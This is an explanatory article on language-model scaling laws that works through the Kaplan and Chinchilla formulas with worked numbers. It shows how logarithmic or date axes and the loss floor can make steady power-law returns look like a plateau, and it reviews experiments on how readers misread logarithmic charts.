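# Logarithmic compute axes and the misreading of power-law returns as a plateau

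## Scaling laws, loss and three meanings of "plateau"

An AI scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's prediction error to the model's size and the amount of computing power and data used to train it. The formulas are power laws, so the error keeps falling as these inputs grow, but each equal gain requires a multiple of the inputs needed for the last. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. Commentators use charts of them to argue over whether AI has reached a "plateau" or hit a "wall".

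The argument continues. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of its models back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers compare their models by this measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used the same figures and found that OpenAI's error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

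### Loss, worked out by hand

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

The standard measure of error is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the next token of text it did not train on. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities used here are invented. If each word is one token, the model might assign 0.10 to "really" after "I", 0.25 to "like" after "I really", and 0.02 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.91, and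 their average, 2.53, is the loss on this sentence.

If a better model doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and leaves the other two words' probabilities unchanged, the last term drops to 3.22 and the average loss falls by 0.23 to 2.30.

No model can reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero, because many words can follow "I really like" and the sentence doesn't determine which one will. Similarly, the best possible forecast of a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and its loss is 0.69 on every toss.

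Raschka points out that two loss figures are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way, with the same amount of preceding context. A loss of 2.5 in one study and 1.9 in another does not by itself show which model is better. Loss also does not count correct answers. A model's result on a task or benchmark is a separate quantity, called its downstream score.

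### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three letters recur in the formulas. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training run takes. A simple rule ties them together:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or four, for a total of six.

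The rule is a good approximation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted operations more fully for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimates. For Chinchilla, the paper's main model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

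### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor, which depends on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of their models was proportional to C^−0.050, N^−0.076 and D^−0.095, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the dataset. Each relation holds only while the other inputs are not in short supply. Because the exponents are so small, a large reduction in loss requires a very large increase in compute, parameters or data.

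| Input | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | −0.050 | 0.89 of what it was | about 1,000,000 times |
| Parameters | −0.076 | 0.84 of what it was | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | −0.095 | 0.80 of what it was | about 1,500 times |

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) emphasizes that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The emphasis is fair, because with an exponent of one twentieth, compute must double twenty times for the loss to halve once.

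These numbers come from models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and about eight orders of magnitude of compute. All the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the trends within that range. They knew the trends could not continue forever, because their formulas predict that loss falls toward zero as compute grows, which is impossible for real text. They estimated that their equations begin to contradict each other at around 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten.

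Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, put the floor into the formula. Their law gives the loss L as a sum:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It should correspond to the unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They come from more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, each trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

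The two papers differ on how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about three. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same fixed schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. To test their claim, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

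Anyone who calculates with the printed constants should know that they are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the printed formula fits them badly. Part of the trouble was rounding. The data exponent had been 0.2849, and cutting it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The new fit is

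L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it agrees with the practice of using about 20 tokens per parameter, which the published version of the formula does not. The floor moved from 1.69 to 1.82 in the process, so it is best to treat it as an estimate. The form of the law survived. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), this way of fitting it is still in wide use.

Because the penalties for limited model size and limited data are separate, loss can level off as models grow if the amount of data stays fixed. Most of the large models just before Chinchilla trained on about 300 billion tokens. With D fixed at that value, the data penalty in the corrected formula stays at 0.13 however large the model becomes, and the loss cannot go below 1.95. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, should already have had a loss of about 2.00. A chart of loss against parameters would have been nearly flat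 by that point, even though the scaling law still held and more data would have lowered the loss.

### Logarithmic axes

Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal amounts, while on a logarithmic axis they represent multiplication by the same factor, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced.

A piano keyboard is a logarithmic axis that most people have seen. The lowest A sounds at 27.5 vibrations a second, and each A above it doubles the frequency of the one before, up to 3,520. Neighbouring As are the same distance apart all along the keyboard, but that distance covers 27.5 vibrations a second at the bottom and 1,760 at the top. If the keys were spaced in proportion to frequency, the lowest four As would all fall in the first sixteenth of the keyboard.

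Compute spans such a wide range that scaling charts nearly always plot it on a logarithmic axis. A log-x chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one, while a log-log chart has two logarithmic axes. A pure power law is a straight line on a log-log chart and a curve on ordinary axes, so the shape of a line is hard to interpret without checking how the axes are scaled.

### Diminishing returns, departure and standstill

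People who say that AI has plateaued may mean any of three things, and the table shows how much these differ. Its values come from the corrected Chinchilla formula at 20 tokens per parameter, and each row has 100 times the compute of the one above. The bottom two rows are extrapolations well beyond the models used to fit the formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Gain on the row above |
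|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.878 | 0.077 |

**Diminishing returns** means that each added unit of input brings less than the one before. In the last column, every hundredfold step gains less than half as much as the step before, and the last step takes ten thousand times as many operations as the first. These shrinking gains follow directly from the fitted law.

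Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* compares an AI model to someone who has absorbed ten good economics books and then reads a hundred more. That person would probably not know even twice as much economics, which the article gives as a reason to doubt the pace of AI progress. In a November 2024 comment on the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern agreed that returns diminish but wrote, "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," and added that developers had been using the measured rate of decline to design their models. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, so returns were already diminishing steeply in the years that people remember as rapid progress.

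**Departure from the law** means results worse than the fitted law predicts for the inputs used. Gwern's *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* argues that a complaint about diminishing returns should mean this, since otherwise it applies to every model ever trained. Suppose a developer trains the trillion-parameter model in the bottom row and measures a loss of 1.920. That is 0.035 better than its predecessor, but less than half the gain the law predicted.

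**Standstill**, the strict sense of "plateau", means no further gain from added input. Here the new model would have a loss of 1.955, the same as a predecessor trained with a hundredth of the compute. That would also depart from the formula, which always predicts some gain. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss varied by roughly 0.02 with the random starting point alone. Far enough along the curve, the predicted gain is smaller than that sort of noise, and a measured standstill is then consistent with the law.

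So a result of 1.878 shows only diminishing returns, though any of the three outcomes might be called a "plateau". The press has not been careful about this distinction. The Bloomberg report that prompted the Econlib article said that three leading companies were "now seeing diminishing returns", but their returns had been diminishing all along. The title of The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* describes a standstill. According to the text, however, benchmark scores had risen and models made fewer things up, but there had been no "massive leap in real-world performance". This criticism concerns the size of the gains and the models' usefulness, and the scaling laws do not measure usefulness.

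A disappointing model is not enough to show a departure from the scaling law, because its loss has to be compared with the law's prediction for the parameter count and training data actually used. Many developers now train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla recipe calls for, since small models are cheaper to run. The teaching text *Scaling Laws* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with those parameter and token counts, and 1.97 for one with Chinchilla's, which requires somewhat less compute. On a chart of loss against compute, the later design would seem worse than the earlier one, although both points follow the same law.

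Gwern made a similar point about the rumours of late 2024 that new models from several companies had fallen short. A training run might have failed outright, or gone smoothly but ended with a worse loss than predicted. The companies might have used ten times the compute of GPT-4 when people were expecting the results of a hundred times. Or the loss might have matched the prediction while benchmark scores did not improve, or the scores might have improved without impressing users. Only a loss above the prediction for the compute and data used counts as a departure from the scaling law, and journalists' second-hand accounts did not show whether that had happened.

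Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, written amid the same rumours, reported hearing nothing from inside the laboratories to suggest that the scaling laws were failing. It did mention curves "starting to bend slightly away" from a straight power law, which developers were correcting by spending more. If that is right, the curves departed slightly from the power law but did not flatten. The article also held that improvement for the average user was slowing. It considered this compatible with the scaling laws, because they relate compute to loss and do not specify how much a lower loss helps the user.

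## One scaling curve drawn on four sets of axes

This section plots the same six losses, which follow a single scaling law, on four sets of axes. On linear axes, the losses drop steeply and then almost level off. On other axes, the same six points can form a perfectly straight descending line. The numbers below are illustrative and use the published Chinchilla constants.

### A law with compute as its only input

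The Chinchilla formula takes two inputs, parameters and tokens, but most scaling charts have only compute along the bottom. To get from one to the other, assume that the developer always splits the compute in the way that gives the lowest loss. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/6N, and a larger model reduces the parameter penalty while it increases the data penalty. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero, which gives

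α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties stay in a fixed ratio and shrink at the same rate as compute grows. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the result as

L(C) = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, κ is 0.154, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.70. Rounding that factor to exactly 0.70 makes κ 0.155, the value used from here on. The starting level is Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.25 at 6 × 10²³ operations, made up of a parameter penalty of 0.08 for its 70 billion parameters and a data penalty of 0.16 for its 1.4 trillion tokens. The floor is 1.69.

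| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Loss | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 0.510 | 2.200 | |
| 6 × 10²² | 0.357 | 2.047 | 0.153 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 0.250 | 1.940 | 0.107 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 0.175 | 1.865 | 0.075 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.123 | 1.813 | 0.052 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.086 | 1.776 | 0.037 |

This table is unreliable as a forecast. Its last three rows lie beyond Chinchilla's own compute, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla method predicts large runs poorly from small ones, with errors that grow as the gap in compute widens. The numbers would also change under the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The floor would be 1.82, Chinchilla's reducible loss would be 0.16, and a tenfold rise in compute would multiply the reducible loss by 0.66. The curve would approach its floor sooner, but its shape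 on each set of axes would be much the same.

### Ordinary axes

Suppose the chart is 20 centimetres wide and runs from the smallest amount of compute in the table to the largest. The point for 6 × 10²⁶ sits at the right edge. The point for 6 × 10²⁵ is 2 centimetres from the left edge, the one for 6 × 10²⁴ is 2 millimetres from it, and the remaining three fall within the first fifth of a millimetre. The last two tenfold steps take up 99 per cent of the width but account for 21 per cent of the fall in loss.

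The slope of the curve explains the picture. Differentiating the compute law gives

dL/dC = −κ × (L − E)/C

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss L − E by 30 per cent. The slope is proportional to (L − E)/C, so it drops to 7 per cent of its previous value at every step and becomes about 600,000 times shallower across the whole table. An extra 10²¹ operations would lower the loss by about 0.012 at the left end and by about 0.00000002 at the right end.

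Such a curve does not level off at any particular amount of compute, and its apparent corner depends on where the chart ends. If the chart ended at 6 × 10²³ instead, started five tenfold steps before that, and had its vertical axis stretched to fit, the curve would look the same, with 79 per cent of the fall in the first hundredth of the width. But the apparent corner would drop a thousandfold, from around 6 × 10²⁴ to around 6 × 10²¹. Someone drawing this chart at any point in the history of language models would have seen an apparent levelling-off in the recent past.

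### A logarithmic compute axis

On a log-x chart each tenfold step gets the same width, 4 centimetres in this case. A small movement along a logarithmic axis changes C in proportion to C itself, so the C in the slope formula cancels:

dL/d(log₁₀ C) = −κ × ln 10 × (L − E) ≈ −0.36 × (L − E)

The slope now depends only on how much reducible loss is left. It still falls by 30 per cent at each step, from 0.18 per tenfold increase at the left end to 0.03 at the right. The curve flattens far more gradually than on ordinary axes, but it would flatten even if every training run went exactly as predicted.

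A straight line on a log-x chart would mean something else, namely logarithmic returns: the same absolute gain for each tenfold increase in compute. Its formula is

L = a − b × log₁₀ C

Here a and b are constants, and b is the gain per tenfold step. This law differs from a power law, though the two can be hard to tell apart over a short range. Suppose a researcher has measured only the two smallest models in the table and extends the trend in three ways.

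| Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithmic returns | Power law without a floor | Power law with a floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 2.200 | 2.200 | 2.200 |
| 6 × 10²² | 2.047 | 2.047 | 2.047 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 1.894 | 1.905 | 1.940 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.741 | 1.772 | 1.865 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.588 | 1.649 | 1.813 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.435 | 1.534 | 1.776 |

One step beyond the data, the losses predicted by logarithmic returns and the floorless power law differ by 0.011, less than the random variation of roughly 0.02 between Kaplan and colleagues' training runs. The power law with a floor already predicts a loss 0.035 higher than the floorless one. If the floor is real, both other laws predict impossible losses by the fifth row. Logarithmic returns would take the loss to zero after about 14 tenfold steps.

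The laws also differ in how the compute required grows with the size of the improvement. It grows exponentially under logarithmic returns and as a power of the improvement under a power law. Forethought's essay finds exponential growth in charts that OpenAI released with its o1 model in September 2024. Those charts plotted accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. The points lay close to a straight line, so equal gains in accuracy took equal multiples of compute. The line has to bend eventually because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

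### Two logarithmic axes

The straight lines on the 2020 log-log charts of Kaplan and colleagues come from laws without a floor, and their slopes are the exponents. The illustrative curve has a floor, and its slope on a log-log chart is

d(log L)/d(log C) = −κ × (L − E)/L

The fraction at the end is the share of the loss that is still reducible. It falls from 23 per cent at the left end of the table to 5 per cent at the right, and the slope shrinks with it from 0.036 to 0.007. The line flattens as it approaches the floor.

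Making the loss axis logarithmic too does almost nothing to straighten the curve. All the losses lie between 1.78 and 2.20, and over such a narrow range a logarithmic axis is nearly the same as an ordinary one. The table gives the share of the chart that each tenfold step occupies.

| Tenfold step ending at | Width, ordinary compute axis | Width, logarithmic compute axis | Height, ordinary loss axis | Height, logarithmic loss axis | Height, logarithmic axis for reducible loss |
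|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² | 0.009% | 20% | 36% | 34% | 20% |
| 6 × 10²³ | 0.09% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 9% | 20% | 12% | 13% | 20% |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 90% | 20% | 9% | 10% | 20% |

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a bend in their results. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of those points, and the three lines gave different predictions. Forethought's essay notes that their curve is not quite straight on a log-log chart and concludes that returns to compute are worse than a power law. That is correct for total loss, but a floor on the loss is enough to bend the curve in this direction, so the bend is compatible with a reducible loss that follows a power law exactly.

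### Subtracting the floor

The fourth chart keeps both logarithmic axes but plots reducible loss in place of total loss. The textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the algebra. Move the floor to the left-hand side of the compute law and take logarithms:

log(L − E) = log K − κ × log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −κ. Each tenfold step now takes a fifth of the width and a fifth of the height, and the line runs from one corner to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that the result holds exactly, by construction, when compute is split as in Chinchilla.

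Nobody can observe the floor. It is estimated in the same fit as the other constants, and a small error in it bends the line. If an analyst subtracts 1.63 from the losses in the illustration, which is 0.06 too little, the apparent reducible loss falls to 73 per cent of its previous value at the first step but only to 80 per cent at the last, so progress seems to be slowing. If the analyst subtracts 1.75 instead, the figures are 66 per cent and 41 per cent, and progress seems to be speeding up. The published and corrected Chinchilla floors are 0.13 apart. Subtracting the corrected floor from the illustrative losses would make the last two rows negative, and they could not be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

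Of the four charts, the one with the straightest line therefore depends most on an assumption. It is the right chart for checking a power law, provided that the analyst estimated the floor without the points being tested and shows how the line changes under different floor estimates.

### The cost of halving the loss

Under the 2020 law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, because the exponent is 0.050 and 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Forethought's essay defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required rises as the twentieth power of accuracy.

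Halving the loss is a large improvement by the standards of modern training runs, and smaller improvements take much less compute. By the same law, a 1 per cent cut in loss takes 1.2 times the compute, a 5 per cent cut takes 2.8 times and a 10 per cent cut takes 8.2 times. Halving the loss takes a million times the compute because it compounds many such cuts.

Once the law has a floor, halving the total loss is different from halving the reducible loss. In the illustration, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 2.20, because 1.10 is far below the floor. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)). From the top row of the table, that would lower the total loss by 12 per cent, to 1.945.

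The exponents 0.050 and 0.155 describe different quantities, the first total loss and the second reducible loss, so the gap between them doesn't show that scaling became three times more effective between the two papers. On a log-log chart of total loss, the illustrative curve has a slope of 0.050 at a loss of about 2.5, which it reaches near 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The match is only suggestive, since the two teams used different text and tokenized it differently. Still, it illustrates how a straight-line fit to small models can yield an exponent that is too optimistic for large ones. The slope can differ from one range to another, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model for this sort of reason.

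### How clipping sets the visible slope

The steepness of a line on paper depends on the exponent and on how the chart's maker sized the axes. Take a log-log chart of a floorless power law that is W centimetres wide and H centimetres high, with X tenfold steps along the bottom and Y tenfold steps up the side. Moving one step to the right covers W/X centimetres, and the line drops by κ × H/Y centimetres. The visible slope is therefore

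κ × (X/Y) × (H/W)

Plotting software usually clips the axes to the range of the data, so Y equals κ × X, the exponent cancels, and the visible slope is H/W. The line runs from the top left corner to the bottom right whether the exponent is 0.5 or 0.05. Forethought's essay makes this point about the 2020 charts, whose lines for compute, data and parameters look about equally steep although the exponents range from 0.050 to 0.095. If a tenfold step had the same length on both axes, a chart showing the loss halve over a million-fold increase in compute would be 1 centimetre high if it were 20 centimetres wide.

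An ordinary vertical axis allows just as much choice. On a 10-centimetre-high log-x chart of the illustrative curve, if the loss axis runs from 0 to 2.5, the whole fall covers 1.7 centimetres and the last tenfold step only 1.5 millimetres, so the right half of the curve looks flat. If the axis runs from 1.75 to 2.25, the fall covers 8.5 centimetres and the last step 7 millimetres. Neither version is dishonest, though zero is an odd starting point for a loss that cannot fall below 1.69.

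Stretching or clipping an axis cannot make a straight line curved or change the ratio between successive drops. On the log-x chart, each drop is 0.70 times the previous one, whatever the axis limits. Readers can check this ratio from the values on the axes, and it is a far better guide to the law than the steepness of the line.

### Operations, effective compute, dollars or dates

So far, the horizontal axis has been the number of training operations. Published charts often use another quantity, and the choice changes what a flattening curve would mean.

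**Operations (FLOP)** are the natural unit for a loss curve, because the scaling laws use them, but they are less suitable for comparing finished products. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later stages, for generating artificial training data, and for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A chart that counts only pre-training would place a distilled model too far to the left. Operation counts also don't measure the physical resources used. Lu distinguishes the work that a scaling law counts from the time and electricity needed to perform it, which depend on the chips, the numerical precision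 and the software.

**Effective compute** is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, each operation counts double. A multiplier m changes the law to

L = E + K/(m × C)^κ

On a logarithmic axis, this moves every point sideways by the same distance, which is 0.30 of a tenfold step for a doubling. Models trained with the new method form a second curve to the left of the old one when the axis shows plain operations, but the two curves coincide when it shows effective compute.

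How fast m grows is disputed. Forethought's essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. They combined many benchmarks into one capability scale, so their estimate can include anything that raises benchmark scores, such as better training data, and may not apply to loss.

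A single multiplier might also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. Forethought's essay treats this progress as a change in the constant, with no effect on how loss responds to compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the compute saved by switching to Chinchilla's split of parameters and data depends on scale, and follows an approximate power law above roughly 10²³ operations. A saving that varies with scale changes the curve's slope as well as its position. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an article from February 2026, shows how this can mislead, using a hypothetical architecture that saves ten times as much at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. Developers who adopted it in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards would seem to have made a further tenfold algorithmic gain just by training larger models.

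The article gives a guess of about tenfold for the total improvement in learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer architecture and the Chinchilla correction. Its author admits to having no experience training language models, so the number deserves less weight than the argument. The article also warns of double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilization may fall from 60 to 40 per cent until engineers bring it back up. Someone might count that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the growth in compute already includes it.

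Effective compute can also hide a departure from a scaling law. If analysts infer the multiplier from the losses they are plotting, the points will fall on the expected curve by construction.

**Dollars** need a date and a description of what they bought. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. On a logarithmic axis of training dollars, the two would be at the same height but almost three factors of ten apart. The article roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning the software to the hardware, and 8 for better data. The hardware and tuning factors don't reduce the number of operations, so the gap on an axis of operations would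 be only about 40-fold.

Most recent figures on falling AI costs concern the price of using a finished model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

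Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely with the method of measurement. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute about threefold of that to algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on current models stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Zhu (2026) calculated in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices fell each year by about 10 per cent when the same models are followed over time, and by about half after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

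These estimates measure different things, and none of them converts training compute into dollars. A chart of benchmark scores against the cost of use could show rapid progress if it tracks the price of reaching a fixed score, or rising costs if it tracks the price of using the latest models. Using either price as the horizontal axis of a training-loss curve would confuse the cost of training a model with the cost of running it.

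**Dates** are the commonest choice of all. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, used them for Anthropic's loss record. A date axis seems to contain no information about compute, but if compute multiplies by a constant factor g each year, then after t years

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

where C₀ is the compute at the start. Equal intervals of time then correspond to equal multiples of compute, and the date axis works as a logarithmic compute axis under another name. Logarithmic returns would give a straight line over time. A power law with a floor would give a flattening curve, just as on the log-x chart.

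Estimates of compute growth imply very different speeds along that axis. Forethought's essay uses a fourfold yearly increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates from November 2026 that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though these cover each company's total compute spending, not individual training runs. It also lists 2.6-fold growth in AI computing capacity in a year. The last column below applies the exponent of the illustrative curve.

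| Quantity that grows | Growth a year | Time for a tenfold rise | Reducible loss left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | 29 months | 86% |
| Training compute | 4 times | 20 months | 81% |
| Effective compute, algorithms improving threefold | 12 times | 11 months | 68% |
| Effective compute, algorithms improving sixfold | 24 times | 9 months | 61% |

The faster compute grows, the more sharply the curve of loss over time bends. Suppose two developers start from the illustrative loss of 1.940. One increases effective compute fourfold a year and lowers the loss by 0.048, 0.039, 0.031 and 0.025 in successive years. The other increases it 24-fold a year and lowers the loss by 0.097, 0.059, 0.036 and 0.022. In the fourth year, the faster developer makes the smaller gain, despite having a much lower loss. Judged only by that year's gain, it would seem to be closer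 to a plateau.

A loss curve plotted against date can also flatten when the relation between loss and compute hasn't changed. If growth in compute slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, a tenfold rise would take 40 months instead of 20, and the curve would immediately become half as steep. Lu considers a more extreme case, in which the yearly budget for hardware and electricity never grows. By Lu's formula, if efficiency doubles every two years, accumulated compute still reaches 90 times its starting value after a decade. Without efficiency gains it reaches only 11 times, because every year adds the same amount. The date axis is then equivalent to a linear compute axis, so the loss curve has the early drop and long level stretch of the first chart. With the illustrative exponent, 69 per cent of the reducible loss would remain after ten years, compared with 50 per cent if efficiency kept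 doubling.

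## How readers misjudge charts with logarithmic axes

Experiments have found that many readers don't check whether a chart's axes are logarithmic, even when they are scientists who publish such charts. This makes the choice of axes matter more. Much of the evidence comes from 2020, when newspapers and governments routinely plotted COVID-19 cases and deaths on logarithmic axes.

### Reading values off the chart

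Heckler, Mikula and Rosenblatt (2013), in *Student accuracy in reading logarithmic plots*, tested and interviewed engineering students in a materials science course. Most had trouble reading correct values from simple logarithmic graphs, and they often mistook the scale for a linear one. For example, the point halfway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic axis is about 32, but someone who reads the axis as linear will put it at 55.

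Professional ecologists make similar mistakes. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. The survey randomly showed each graph with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. On the overall measure, 93 per cent of respondents interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the log-log graphs. On one question, the figures were 86 per cent and 9 per cent. The society's mailing list has about 8,000 addresses, so the respondents may not be typical ecologists, but because the graphs were assigned randomly, this can't explain the difference between the two kinds of graph.

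The most worrying detail in Menge's *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, an informal account of the survey, is that respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. Age, gender and career stage made no difference either. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread one of its logarithmic axes, taking distances of 1 to 100 metres for 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ metres.

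The largest COVID-19 experiment on comprehension is Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. In April 2020 the team randomly assigned 2,074 Americans to see a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis, and asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. With the linear axis 84 per cent answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent with the logarithmic axis. To rule out prior knowledge, the team also asked a similar question about an invented infection. For that question, the published regression implies that 92 per cent answered correctly with the linear axis and 10 per cent with the logarithmic one.

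Such a low score suggests that people were misreading the chart in the same way rather than guessing. Suppose deaths rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in one week and from 2,000 to 3,500 in the next. The second increase is larger (1,500 deaths against 1,000), but it takes up less height on a logarithmic axis because deaths grew 1.75-fold that week and twofold the week before. A reader who compares the heights will wrongly conclude that deaths rose by more in the first week.

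Participants also had to predict what the death toll, then 39,014, would be a week later. The average prediction was 71,250 in the logarithmic group and 63,429 in the linear group, and the actual figure was 54,256. According to the regression, 64 per cent of the logarithmic group and 53 per cent of the linear group made predictions outside the 99 per cent range of a standard forecasting model. The two groups were about equally confident.

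A reader commenting on the team's summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), objected that the questions suited the linear chart. The questions mostly asked people to compare or extend slopes over a week, and the logarithmic axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. The team replied that it could not rule out that people would do better with logarithmic charts if the questions were different or the axis were better drawn.

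A later experiment supports the objection. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of invented daily case counts in three countries. On one question, which required reading a value halfway up the space between 100 and 1,000, 86 per cent answered correctly with the linear version of the chart and 42 per cent with the logarithmic version, where many of the rest answered 500 instead of 300. But when the students had to decide which of two other countries the Czech Republic's outbreak would come to resemble, 96 per cent were correct with the logarithmic chart and 60 per cent with the linear one. A linear axis compresses the early part of exponential growth against the bottom of the chart, where fast and slow outbreaks look alike.

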